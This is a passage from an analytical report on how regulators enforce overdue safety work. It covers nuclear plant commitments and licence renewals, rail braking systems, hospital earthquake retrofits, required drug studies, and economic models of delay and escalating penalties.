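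The auditors interviewed 54 NRC staff and accompanied project managers on three of their regular audits of licensees' commitments. They read all 88 reports of these audits that the agency had published between January 2004 and February 2009. They found that project managers could not independently produce a full list of the commitments a licensee had made, even those that staff considered important to safety. The agency depended on licensees to track their commitments and report which ones they had finished.

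This left gaps in the regular audits. About half of the project managers interviewed said they would not check the completed work in person, although all of the branch chiefs interviewed thought they should. On one audit, the project manager had missed an entire year of commitments. When the auditors mentioned this, the manager saw no need to add them because the licensee also did its own audits.

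The clearest consequence was that a licensee still had not completed work it committed to in 1979 for safety when NRC inspectors came across the commitment in 2007. In another case, a licensee had only promised to run its reactor at lower power than its licence allowed. NRC staff said breaking the promise could have made the plant less safe, and an agency lawyer later confirmed that the limit should have been in the licence. The NRC Office of the Inspector General did not search systematically for such cases, so it could not say how common they were.

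The agency generally agreed with the audit's recommendations, and NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2013) describes its response. The agency introduced a training course that project managers would have to repeat every two years. It also told them to look for commitments that the NRC had wrongly relied on, and to open a formal tracking number for any that needed further work. Audits published between April and December 2012 found no such commitments. A later audit of Limerick in Pennsylvania found six, although the licensee had carried out all the promised actions.

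The NRC decided against a central database. To show that one would be impractical, it cited Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where the licensee was tracking about 5,300 regulatory commitments. But only 77 of those were still open, and the inspector general had suggested tracking only commitments that were important to safety or necessary for an approval. A list that short would be manageable and might have caught the 1979 commitment decades earlier. The inspector general still accepted the alternative measures and closed the recommendation in November 2013.

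NRC staff said that misused commitments were uncommon, partly because the staff's written evaluations often did not discuss commitments and so documented no legal reliance on them. This may be legally correct, but it is an especially weak argument because a reviewer can rely on a commitment without mentioning it in the evaluation, and a search of documents would miss that reliance.

### Turkey Point and the postponed tests

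Licence renewal can postpone safety work, as it did at Turkey Point, south of Miami. The postponed work is a test, not an upgrade, so no safety equipment is missing, but the test helps establish whether the reactor vessels can safely withstand more decades of use.

The vessel is the thick steel container around the reactor core. Neutrons from the core gradually make the steel brittle. If operators had to flood a hot vessel with cold water in an emergency, brittle steel could crack and let out the water that keeps the fuel from melting. Plants therefore keep capsules containing samples of the same metal inside the vessel. Every so often, the licensee removes a capsule and engineers strike the samples with a heavy hammer to test how easily they break.

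Florida Power & Light (FPL), which runs Turkey Point, removed at least six capsules in the plant's first 30 years. WGCU, a public broadcaster in Florida, reported in 2025 that the company had not removed and tested one since 2002. In December 2019, about 17 years after the last test, the NRC extended the licences of both reactors from 60 to 80 years.

The schedule slipped because the 1982 testing standard ties the last test to the end of the vessel's life. The last capsule should come out once it has absorbed between one and two times the peak radiation dose that the vessel will have received by then. End of life meant 40 years when the standard was written, but licensees later took it to mean 60 years and then 80, and the NRC agreed. Each renewal therefore delayed the test, even though the result matters more as a vessel ages.

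Plants have reasonable technical grounds for waiting to remove capsules. They have few left, and many of the spare ones have not absorbed enough radiation to represent the most exposed steel. A capsule that stays in longer can show what the metal will be like near the end of 80 years of operation. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an industry body, also argues that a severe fracture is unlikely and that removing capsules is expensive and exposes workers to radiation. Its argument relies partly on pooled test results from similar plants.

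FPL declined to discuss the condition of its vessels, but said that its maintenance and inspections were more than adequate and that the NRC had approved the renewal after a thorough review. The NRC also let FPL postpone the next direct examination of the vessels by ten years, to 2033. Earlier examinations had found 19 flaws around the core in one vessel and 26 in the other. The NRC accepted FPL's argument that the flaws were unlikely to become dangerous before then.

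But the evidence from other plants can't fully replace a sample of Turkey Point's own steel. In 2022 a senior adviser at the NRC warned of "an increasing gap in plant-specific surveillance data" and growing uncertainty about the condition of vessels. According to estimates in internal NRC documents, about a third of the country's pressurised water reactors would absorb so much radiation over 80 years that the agency's predictions might understate the damage. Even if the last capsule had to stay in place, these concerns were a good reason for the NRC to seek new physical evidence before it granted another 20 years of operation.

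At Diablo Canyon in California, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had also gone about two decades without testing a capsule. Two groups sued, but federal appeal judges rejected the case. The judges said they shared the groups' concerns but ruled that a postponement did not change the licence and so gave the groups no right to a hearing. They added that any further delay could expose a future renewal to a legal challenge.

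### Faster decisions and less outside review

The NRC renewed Diablo Canyon's licences on 2 April 2026. POWER, a trade magazine, reported that this was the hundredth renewed licence the agency had issued. PG&E had applied in 2023. The two reactors' original 40-year licence terms ended in November 2024 and August 2025, but the NRC allowed both to keep running while it finished the review.

In 2007 an application typically took two years and $20 million to prepare, so a licensee that expected to fail would probably not have applied. A hundred approvals are therefore not in themselves proof that the NRC is lenient. But the agency now has less time to examine each application, because President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to decide on renewals within a year.

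The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* lists twelve completed reviews for operation from 60 to 80 years. Six took about 20 to 24 months. The quickest, for Robinson in South Carolina, took just under 13 months and ended in April 2026. The slowest, for Point Beach and St. Lucie, took almost five years. In 2022 the commissioners ruled that the agency's general environmental study did not cover operation beyond 60 years, so staff had to do more environmental work at several plants. The length of the two slowest reviews therefore does not mean that the NRC examined those plants' safety more thoroughly.

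A good safety review may still fit into twelve months. The database searches that reviewers neglected before the 2007 audit took only hours. The time limit would matter more if the NRC wanted to see a new test result or finished equipment before deciding. It could still refuse the application or attach a condition, but it would have less time to wait.

The NRC is also ending the requirement that independent experts review licence renewals. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of such experts, has reviewed every renewal application. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that the agency published a rule ending this requirement on 17 November 2026. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The commissioners could still ask the committee to review a particular case.

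Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the change would direct the committee's expertise to new and important safety questions, and the committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, also spoke in favour of it. Their position is partly reasonable, because a hundredth renewal raises fewer new questions than a new type of reactor. The committee was also an incomplete safeguard. Its members told the auditors in 2006 that they relied on the staff's reports, the same ones that contained so many copied passages. But the members could still question the staff's conclusions, and under the new rule nobody outside the staff will routinely do so before a renewal.

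### Canada, France and Britain

In Canada, a missing upgrade can affect the renewal decision. After a periodic safety review, the licensee writes an "integrated implementation plan", which lists the improvements it will make and when. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission considers the review's results when it renews the licence. It has also made carrying out the plan a licence condition, so a licensee that abandons an upgrade breaches its licence.

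The commission used a stricter version of this at Darlington, near Toronto, where the licensee was rebuilding four reactors. For each rebuilt reactor to return to full service, the licensee had to get permission before loading fuel, before leaving the secured shutdown state, and before exceeding 1 per cent and then 35 per cent of full power. At each of these four points, the regulator could check that the work due by then was complete. Because the reactor was already shut down, the regulator could withhold permission without ordering a running plant to stop.

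A binding plan does not guarantee that the work will be done on time. South Africa's regulator also tied Koeberg's renewal to an implementation plan, and Eskom still missed dates. A regulator can also agree to change the dates in a plan. The Canadian system is better designed to enforce upgrades, but its record is not proven to be better because it is unclear how often Canadian licensees meet their original dates.

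French and British licences have no end date, so regulators there have no renewal to refuse. In France, the regulator can impose improvements with binding deadlines after each reactor's ten-yearly review. In February 2021 ASN set the general conditions for the country's 32 oldest reactors to run beyond 40 years. EDF had to make many of the improvements during each reactor's ten-yearly shutdown and finish others over the following years. ASN also required EDF to report annually on its progress and on whether it and its contractors had the capacity to finish on time. Reporting on capacity is useful because a shortage of engineers or suppliers can show up years before anyone misses a deadline.

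British licensees also review each plant every ten years, and they have a continuing legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator can act between reviews, because reactors must shut periodically for inspection and maintenance and need its consent to restart. At Hunterston B in Scotland, one reactor shut in March 2018 for a planned inspection of its graphite core, and engineers found more cracks than expected. It stayed shut until August 2020, when the regulator accepted the evidence that it could run safely. Like the Turkey Point tests, this case concerned ageing and not an upgrade. But British regulators get such an opportunity every few years, much more often than American renewals, which come twenty years apart.

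## How many required upgrades are finished on railways, in hospitals and for medicines

Much of the evidence on nuclear upgrades comes from plants and requirements that became known because they caused trouble. The evidence is broader for three American programmes, where officials or researchers have counted the work across a whole industry: automatic braking on railways, earthquake strengthening of hospitals in California, and studies that drug companies must do after a medicine goes on sale. The studies are included, though they aren't upgrades in the everyday sense, because they add to the safety analysis of a product already in use and companies must submit them to a regulator by a set date.

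### Automatic braking on railways

Positive train control (PTC) stops a train when its driver fails to. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and receives speed limits and permission to proceed by radio. It calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. According to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020), the systems are designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering areas where crews are working, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

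In September 2008, a commuter train driver distracted by text messages passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The next month, Congress required railroads to install positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or especially toxic chemicals.

Congress had set that date before anyone had a system that every railroad could use. American locomotives often run on other companies' tracks, so each railroad's equipment had to work with the others'. The railroads also needed radio frequencies, new software and thousands of trackside antennas. In 2013 the federal communications regulator held up many of the antennas while it decided how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites. Commuter railroads, which depend on public money, had trouble paying for the work.

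On 12 May 2015 an Amtrak passenger train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 miles per hour, more than twice the speed limit, and derailed, killing eight people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded that positive train control (PTC) would have prevented the derailment. PTC was not yet working on that stretch, and the deadline for it was still seven months away. An older signalling system already slowed southbound trains approaching the curve, and Amtrak extended that protection to northbound trains within days of the accident. Amtrak could have taken this inexpensive interim measure earlier.

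By that autumn most railroads were far from ready. Many warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals on 1 January, because running without PTC would be illegal. In October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. It also allowed up to two more years for any railroad that by then had installed all its hardware, obtained its radio frequencies, trained its staff and begun running PTC on part of its network.

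In December 2017, after Congress had extended the 2015 deadline, another Amtrak train took a curve too fast near DuPont, Washington, and three passengers died. PTC was not operating there either. Under the original deadline, the train could not lawfully have carried passengers on that line without PTC.

The conditions attached to the last two years were clearly better than a single distant deadline, because a railroad that put off the slow work of buying hardware or training staff would not qualify for more time. Only a handful of railroads had finished by the end of 2018, but the others had done enough to qualify.

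The public could also follow the railroads' progress every quarter. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), which regulates railway safety, reported that positive train control (PTC) covered 99.6 per cent of the 57,537 required route miles on 30 September 2020, with about 223 miles left. The railroads supplied these figures, but the regulator had to certify each system. On 29 December the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required miles and that every system met the technical requirements. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* reports that the systems of all 41 railroads, including 28 commuter lines, could work together.

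The regulator said the industry finished "prior to the statutory deadline", which is true only of the 2020 deadline. The industry finished five years after the original one. The law allowed fines for railroads that broke their approved schedules, but the bigger threat was always having to stop running trains. It is unclear how much the regulator collected in fines.

### Earthquake strengthening in California's hospitals

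The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 forced several hospitals in the Los Angeles area to evacuate patients. That year California passed a law governing the strength of hospital buildings that provide acute care (short-term inpatient treatment). *Seismic Compliance Data By County for General Acute Care Hospitals*, from the state's Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI), explains the ratings that the state gives each building. A building rated 1 may collapse in a strong earthquake. A building rated 2 is unlikely to endanger many lives but may be unusable or beyond repair afterwards. A building rated 5 should be able to keep serving the public.

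The law originally gave owners until 1 January 2008 to deal with buildings rated 1, and until 1 January 2030 for those rated 2. HCAI now gives the deadline for buildings rated 1 as 1 January 2020, "unless an approved extension has been granted". Delays measured from the state's current date would leave out the twelve years after the original deadline.

HCAI's *Seismic Deadline Extensions Granted for California Hospitals* refers to extensions under seven separate bills. HCAI's building-by-building list, *Extensions for Hospital Buildings as of 2/20/2026* (2026), is 254 pages long. It shows that the Ehman Building at Alta Bates Summit Medical Center received an extension to January 2015, seven years past the original date. That building is now rated 2, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how many buildings might still collapse.

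The most favourable completion figure comes from an industry group, the California Hospital Association, which claims that more than 98 per cent of hospital buildings meet the standard for remaining standing in an earthquake. Its *2030 Seismic Requirements* adds that every hospital will meet the standard by mid-2026. It is unclear whether they all did so, or how many buildings had met it by 2008. Outsiders can check the association's claim against building ratings that the state updates about every two weeks.

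Even an accurate percentage would not show how many buildings had been strengthened, because an owner can also comply by moving all acute care out of a building, according to HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Frequently Asked Questions*. That protects inpatients, but the owner can keep using the building for other purposes, and the people inside may still be at risk. An official count can treat this as compliance, just as the NRC's tables dropped unfinished work when a reactor closed.

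By 2030, each acute care building must have a structural rating of at least 3, and its equipment must meet a separate standard that includes enough water and fuel for 72 hours without outside supplies. The California Hospital Association argues that the state will force any building that doesn't meet these requirements to close, and that hospitals would have to divert "tens of billions of dollars" from patient care to comply. A 2019 RAND study that the association sponsored estimated the cost at $34 billion to $143 billion. The range is wide because strengthening an old building costs far less than replacing it, and nobody knew how many owners would have to replace theirs.

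The association has a strong case where a hospital is the only one for miles. Closing it would harm patients immediately, whereas a severe earthquake may not come for decades. Most of the buildings still at issue are not expected to collapse, so the danger to people inside is much smaller than it was in 1994. But the 2030 standard is meant to keep hospitals working when thousands of injured people may need them. Owners will have had 36 years to prepare, and some of the cost now due is the result of waiting.

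HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Plan, and AB 869 Delays Beyond 2030 Deadline* (2025) explains how hospitals that meet certain criteria can get up to three years beyond the state's 2030 deadline. A broader bill, summarised by LegiPlex, would have allowed extensions to 2035 but did not become law. Every hospital that does not yet meet the 2030 standard must submit a compliance plan, according to HCAI's *Seismic Compliance Deadlines for GAC Hospitals*. HCAI's *Hospital Seismic Safety* adds that hospitals must post signs showing how their buildings are rated. The plans and signs make late projects visible before the final deadline. It is unclear how much the state has collected in fines for missed dates.

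### Studies that drug companies owe after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a medicine before anyone knows how it affects children or whether it has rare side effects. It can then require the company to do more studies, or merely accept a commitment to do them. Before Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007, companies had not begun 899 of 1,259 outstanding studies, as the Los Angeles Times' *Many drug studies not begun, FDA says* reported.

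According to the FDA's latest annual *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, companies had 1,636 required studies open on 30 September 2024. Of these, 1,147 (70 per cent) were on schedule, but companies had not yet started 616 of them. The FDA counts an unstarted study as on schedule until its planned starting date passes. This is fair to the companies, but it gives little indication of whether they will finish those studies on time. The other 489 open studies were off schedule, nearly all because of delays.

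A count of open studies also leaves out everything that companies have finished. It is more informative to follow all the studies that the FDA required in a single year. The agency's figures for fiscal year 2018 show what had happened to them at least six years later:

| Status on 30 September 2024 | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled, with the FDA's agreement | 112 | 35% |
| Final report submitted | 19 | 6% |
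| Under way and on schedule | 33 | 10% |
| Not started, but not yet due to start | 13 | 4% |
| Delayed | 75 | 24% |
| Released | 64 | 20% |

The FDA writes that "most" requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled, but in the group it gives as its example, only 35 per cent were. Its figure for 2019 is 40 per cent.

"Released" means that the FDA dropped the requirement because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the company had withdrawn the drug. Of the 237 requirements that the agency closed in fiscal 2024, 81, or about a third, were released without a finished study. The agency replaced only 19 of those with a revised requirement. Many releases are probably sensible, such as those for drugs that are no longer sold.

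For most types of study, the FDA measures lateness from the original schedule, even if it has accepted the company's reasons for falling behind. But when it extends the deadline for a study in children, the new date "is considered the original due date", so a company can be years behind its first plan and still count as on schedule. Even with extensions treated this way, 252 of the 620 open paediatric studies were late.

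*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by taking the original deadlines from the FDA's approval letters. It covers the paediatric studies required for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 studies originally due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 122 (55 per cent), including 54 (24 per cent) on time. The FDA had extended or replaced 126 of the 222 deadlines, moving the due date by 2.9 years on average.

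Doctors keep prescribing these drugs to children while they wait for the results. The studies had added information to the labels of only 64 of the 117 drugs. When a study failed to show that a drug was safe and effective in children, the warning took an average of 8.3 years to reach the label, although this is the information doctors most need early. New approvals for use in children took an average of 5.7 years. The 8.3-year average is rough because only seven drugs had such warnings.

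Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because few children have any particular disease and families may see no reason to join a trial if their doctor can already prescribe the drug. But McGonigle and colleagues could not tell how much of the delay this explained, because the reasons the FDA publishes for extensions are often vague, such as needing more time to prepare a report. The agency grants about 70 per cent of extension requests.

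### Why counts of the same programme disagree

In 2017 researchers and the FDA published very different assessments of postmarketing studies of medicines. Steven Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010, according to The Rheumatologist. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*, reports that they found 54 per cent complete after five to six years and 20 per cent never started. FDA officials replied that 88 per cent of requirements were progressing on schedule.

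Both figures could be right, since a study can be on schedule and still be years from completion. The FDA fairly objected that the researchers had mixed binding requirements with commitments, and had counted as "not started" some studies that companies might have begun and then ended. But the percentage on schedule did not measure how much evidence doctors had received, which was the researchers' main concern.

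The Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy's *Evolving nature of evidence required by FDA to approve new drugs* (2022) describes 474 requirements and commitments for drugs approved from 2013 to 2016. About three-quarters of those finished or due by the end of 2020 were late. But half of the studies that companies completed late were no more than about six months behind.

RAPS's *Study* reports a much higher completion rate, with companies finishing 76 of 88 trials for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. Those trials are few compared with the roughly 300 requirements the FDA creates each year, so they probably aren't typical.

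### Penalties that the FDA rarely used or did not have

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to fine companies that fail, without good cause, to do required safety studies. Ten years later it had not fined anyone, and Mezher found only one warning letter on the subject, sent to Merck Sharp & Dohme about two diabetes drugs. An FDA spokesperson said the agency gives companies a chance to correct the problem before taking enforcement action. The Kaiser Permanente Institute for Health Policy reported in 2022 that the FDA still had not issued any fines.

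For paediatric studies, the law did not allow fines until 2026. The FDA's usual response was to publish a letter saying the company had not complied, which it could send only after the final deadline. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) followed 137 studies, 65 of which fell behind at some point. The FDA sent letters about nine. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still unfinished a median of 4.1 years after the letter. These results give little reason to think that publicity alone is enough. They don't prove that letters are useless, because the companies that received them had already missed their final deadlines and may have had the most difficult studies.

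Congress changed the law on 3 February 2026 to let the FDA seek financial and criminal penalties if a company has not shown due diligence, according to *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026). The FDA must first send a letter and allow 45 days for a reply, and it still can't withdraw a drug's approval over a missing paediatric study. Karst, who writes on drug law, warns that these studies can make a profitable drug worthless. He says a company might avoid them by winning approval for a generic copy of its own drug, which would carry no paediatric duty, and then giving up the original approval. He knows of no company that has done this.

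### Confirming drugs that the FDA approved early

The FDA grants accelerated approval to some drugs for serious illnesses based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do better. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) identified 177 of these trials for approvals between January 2012 and July 2021. By September 2021, 100 were complete or due, and 54 of those were late. For 27 of the late trials, the company had since met the requirement or the FDA had released it, a median of one year after the deadline. For another three, the company had withdrawn the approved use. The other 24 trials were unfinished and a median of 1.8 years overdue.

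A law passed in December 2022 gave the FDA more power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The law also requires companies to report their progress about every six months, and it simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug whose trial fails to confirm the benefit. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the earlier procedure as lengthy and constrained by legal provisions.

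Requiring companies to start confirmatory trials before approval is probably the most useful of these changes, because that is when a company has most to lose by delaying and patients can't yet get the drug by prescription. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that companies finished confirmatory cancer trials sooner if they had begun them before approval. However, companies may have chosen to start early on the drugs they were most confident about, so compulsory early starts may not have the same effect.

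By September 2024 companies were behind schedule on 19 of 113 open trials of this kind (17 per cent), compared with 25 per cent of open safety studies and 41 per cent of open paediatric studies. It is too soon to credit the new law for the lower rate, because many of the trials predate it and others were not yet due to start.

### How these industries compare with nuclear power

| Programme | Total counted | Done by the original date | Done by the latest count | Later dates granted | Penalties |
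|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | 57,536 route miles, 41 railroads | Far from complete in 2015 | 100% in December 2020 | To 2018 for all, then up to two more years for most | Fines possible, total unclear |
| California hospitals, buildings that may collapse | All acute care hospital buildings | Share in 2008 unclear | Over 98%, by the industry's count | Under seven bills, number of buildings unclear | Loss of acute care use, any fines unclear |
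| Paediatric drug studies | 222 due by the end of 2024 | 24% | 55% | 126 studies extended or replaced | No fines allowed before February 2026 |
| Confirmatory drug trials | 100 complete or due by September 2021 | 46% | 76%, including releases and withdrawals | Not counted | No fines by 2022 |

Missing the first deadline seems to be common, even among cases that weren't chosen for being notorious, so Japan's record of one reactor in twelve finishing on time, though poor, is less unusual than it looks on its own.

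In all three industries, the strongest penalty would also have hurt the public, because commuters would have lost their trains and patients would have lost a hospital or a medicine. Congress and California's legislature therefore postponed the deadlines, and the FDA rarely did more than send letters. French regulators faced the same problem with EDF's reactors. The railways still reached full completion, perhaps because Congress demanded visible progress in return for more time. Paediatric studies had the weakest penalties and the lowest completion rate, but they also depend on finding enough sick children whose parents will agree to a trial. Comparing the three industries therefore can't separate the effect of the penalties from the difficulty of the work.

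Nuclear upgrades differ from these programmes in ways that could make them easier or harder to finish. The NRC has inspectors stationed at each plant who can check equipment directly. The FDA relies heavily on companies' annual reports, and it did not receive 101 of the 750 it expected in fiscal 2024. However, railroads could share much of their technology, while the owner of an old reactor often has to design an upgrade around one particular building. Hospitals can also move patients to another wing during the work, an option that reactors lack.

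A nuclear licensee can post a fire patrol until it repairs a barrier, but no similar stopgap can give doctors the information missing from an overdue drug study, such as the right dose for a child. A drug company may also lose sales if the study's results are unfavorable, a risk that a nuclear licensee doesn't face when it installs a backup pump.

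## Why operators delay, in models, statistics and field experiments

Companies miss upgrade deadlines on railways, in hospitals and at reactors, so the reasons probably go beyond the difficulties of nuclear engineering. Money could be a reason in any industry, because a company that puts off an expensive upgrade keeps its cash for longer. Economists have modeled when delay pays, and some have tested their models on inspection records or in experiments with working regulators.

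### What a year's delay is worth

Let C be the cost of an upgrade and r the licensee's cost of capital, which is the yearly return that its lenders and shareholders expect. Postponing the work for a year saves about rC. Let p be the chance that the regulator penalises the delay during that year, and F the cost of the penalty to the licensee. A licensee that cares only about money gains by waiting if

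rC > pF

At a 7 per cent cost of capital, delaying a $100 million upgrade saves $7 million a year. A 900-megawatt reactor at full power produces 21,600 megawatt-hours a day, worth about $1.1 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. A shutdown of about a week would therefore cancel a year's saving. Lost sales slightly overstate the operator's loss because a shut reactor uses no fuel, but most of a nuclear plant's other costs continue.

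Fines are much smaller unless they accumulate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) keeps the maximum at $372,240 per violation, per day. The table below shows how likely each penalty would have to be to outweigh the $7 million saving.

| Penalty | Cost to the licensee | Chance needed to outweigh the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum NRC fine for one day | $0.37 million | Too small even if certain |
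| Maximum NRC fine every day for 30 days | $11.2 million | 63% |
| Maximum NRC fine every day for a year | $136 million | 5% |
| One week's shutdown | $7.6 million | 93% |
| 30 days' shutdown | $32.4 million | 22% |
| One year's shutdown | $394 million | 2% |

In theory, the NRC could make delay unprofitable with fines alone if it charged the maximum every day. Its past fines were far lower. *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that American plants had paid $18.5 million since 1987, for everything from improper releases of radioactivity to workers sleeping on the job. That is roughly $35,000 per reactor per year, which is a tiny fraction of the saving in the example even after adjusting for inflation. The NRC updated its enforcement policy in February 2026, but the changes listed in its *Revision of the NRC Enforcement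 Policy* (2026) concern other matters, such as lost radioactive sources.

The maximum fine also applies only to breaches of the law, regulations and orders, so a licensee that has merely broken a commitment or has obtained an extension doesn't face it. For many overdue upgrades, p is therefore close to zero. Those licensees care instead about the chance that the regulator will refuse more time.

The formula leaves out some other costs and benefits. An accident could destroy the licensee's own plant, which gives it a selfish reason to hurry, but a weak one when the accident is very rare. An upgrade that removes a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss saves the licensee an average of only $100,000 a year. On the other hand, a utility that can recover the cost of the upgrade from its customers, with a profit, may have no financial reason to wait.

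Waiting also preserves the chance of never having to pay for the upgrade, because the regulator may weaken the requirement or the plant may close first. If the chance of this is 5 per cent a year, delay saves another $5 million on average, and it would take a shutdown of 11 days, rather than about a week, to cancel the total gain. American licensees had reason to hope for relief because the regulator had granted roughly 900 exemptions from the fire protection rules. Each time a regulator relaxes a requirement for one licensee, waiting becomes more attractive to the others.

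### Why licensees may not believe the largest threat

The chance that a regulator will impose a penalty depends partly on the penalty's size. Shutting a needed reactor for a year could raise electricity prices or cause shortages, and the licensee knows that the regulator will hesitate. A 2 per cent chance of a year's shutdown would outweigh the saving from delay, but if the licensee puts the chance at 1 per cent, the expected cost is $3.9 million and delay still pays. A two-week shutdown costs only about $15 million, but a 50 per cent chance of it would be enough to deter the same licensee.

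The regulator's incentives also change once the deadline passes. Before then, it wants the licensee to believe that it will close the plant if the upgrade is late. Once that threat has failed, closing the plant would hurt the public immediately, in return for a reputation for enforcing deadlines that may be useful years later. A regulator concerned mainly with this year's electricity supply will usually give in.

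According to *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018), bankruptcy laws, political pressure and legal caps similarly restrict the penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can impose. If the agency drove companies out of business over small violations, it would lose political support for the law it enforces.

Licensees also face less risk of enforcement when others are late too, as with EDF's late generators in France. So a licensee that expects its competitors to miss a deadline has less reason to meet it.

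An automatic rule like the one that shut Sendai makes the threat of closure more believable, because the reactor closes unless the regulator acts to keep it open. The regulator still faces pressure, but it comes in the months before the deadline, when licensees can ask the regulator to change the rule.

### From large fines to a ladder of sanctions

The delay formula is a version of a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker treated breaking the law as a rational choice, in which an offender compares the gain with the likely punishment. In the simplest form of the model, a 70 per cent chance of a $10 million fine deters as well as a 7 per cent chance of a $100 million fine. Since inspections are expensive, a regulator could save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. This works only if the regulator imposes the heavy fine, which the previous examples give reason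 to doubt.

Becker's model also doesn't easily explain why so many companies obey. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out that people often comply even when inspections are infrequent. In 1988 Winston Harrington offered an explanation that didn't require large fines. In his model, the regulator puts companies into a lenient group or a strict one, which faces more inspections and higher fines. A company can be moved into the strict group for a violation and returned to the lenient group if it then complies.

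Suppose a company in the strict group faces a $1 million fine for a violation, and returning to the lenient group would save it $3 million over the following years. Obeying is then worth up to $4 million to the company. By treating companies according to their history, the regulator can deter violations more strongly with the same fine. However, companies in the lenient group may break the rules, since the penalty for a first offence is low.

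Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Their behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the researchers could explain by assuming that people calculate imperfectly. A nuclear licensee has lawyers and financial analysts, so it may respond more closely to incentives than the participants did, but the result is a reason not to expect a precise threshold at which everyone complies.

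Harrington's mechanism depends on repeated encounters, but a licensee installs a backup pump only once. If the regulator considers only that pump, the licensee can't earn better treatment later by complying. But the licensee also has many other requirements to meet and needs the regulator's approval for many kinds of changes. If one upgrade is seriously overdue, the regulator could scrutinize everything else the licensee does more closely until the upgrade is finished.

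In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a broader approach, in which regulators begin with persuasion and move up a ladder of sanctions if a company doesn't cooperate. Warning letters come next, then fines and criminal penalties, and finally suspension or loss of the licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the ladder as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom.

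The severe sanctions at the top are supposed to make persuasion work, so the regulator has to be willing to use them. It also needs steps in between, because a regulator that can only send a letter or close the plant will usually send the letter, as the FDA did with late paediatric studies. For a late reactor upgrade, the middle steps could include daily fines, a limit on power output or a refusal to let the plant restart after its next refuelling. These would cost the operator enough to matter, but are mild enough for it to believe the regulator would impose them.

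The ladder's weakness is that a licensee can delay by cooperating just enough at each step to avoid the next one. An upgrade may fall years behind before the regulator reaches a severe sanction. Regulators also find it hard to judge cooperation when a licensee answers every letter politely but orders no equipment.

### Escalating fines for air pollution

The best statistical evidence for escalation comes from American air pollution law. During the period studied, the EPA classed an industrial plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". For example, an oil refinery in Texas became a high priority violator in 2011, after a valve that should have been open was closed, causing a leak of benzene and other chemicals. Because of this status, regulators doubled the fine for another small release in 2012. The refinery left the category in 2013, after investing twice in pollution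 control.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this kind of escalation achieves. Their 2018 working paper, revised in 2019, describes the data, which cover 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Average treatment differed greatly between the categories:

| In an average quarter | Compliant | Regular violator | High priority violator |
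|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine, including plants not fined | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

These averages alone don't prove that escalation works, because high priority violators also had worse problems. The researchers therefore built a model in which each plant's operator weighs the cost of investing against future fines, inspections and time in a bad category. They chose the cost values that made the model best match the plants' observed behaviour, then simulated other enforcement policies.

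The simpler version of their model, which gives every plant the same costs, provides figures for the delay formula. For a plant, being a high priority violator is equivalent to a fine of $10,900 every quarter, which with the actual fines comes to about $76,000 a year. An investment is equivalent to a $480,000 fine, so postponing it for a year at 7 per cent saves about $34,000. A high priority violator therefore loses by waiting, while a regular violator, whose fines average about $2,400 a year, gains. This rough calculation ignores extra inspections and the possibility that an investment won't solve the problem.

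The published simulations suggest that escalating fines work much better than equal ones. If regulators fined both groups of violators equally and collected the same total, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. To keep pollution at its actual level without escalation, they would have to collect 519 per cent more in fines. One reason is that plants differ in their costs, which regulators can't see. Under escalating fines, plants with cheap solutions can fix their problems early, and those that delay face the threat of larger fines.

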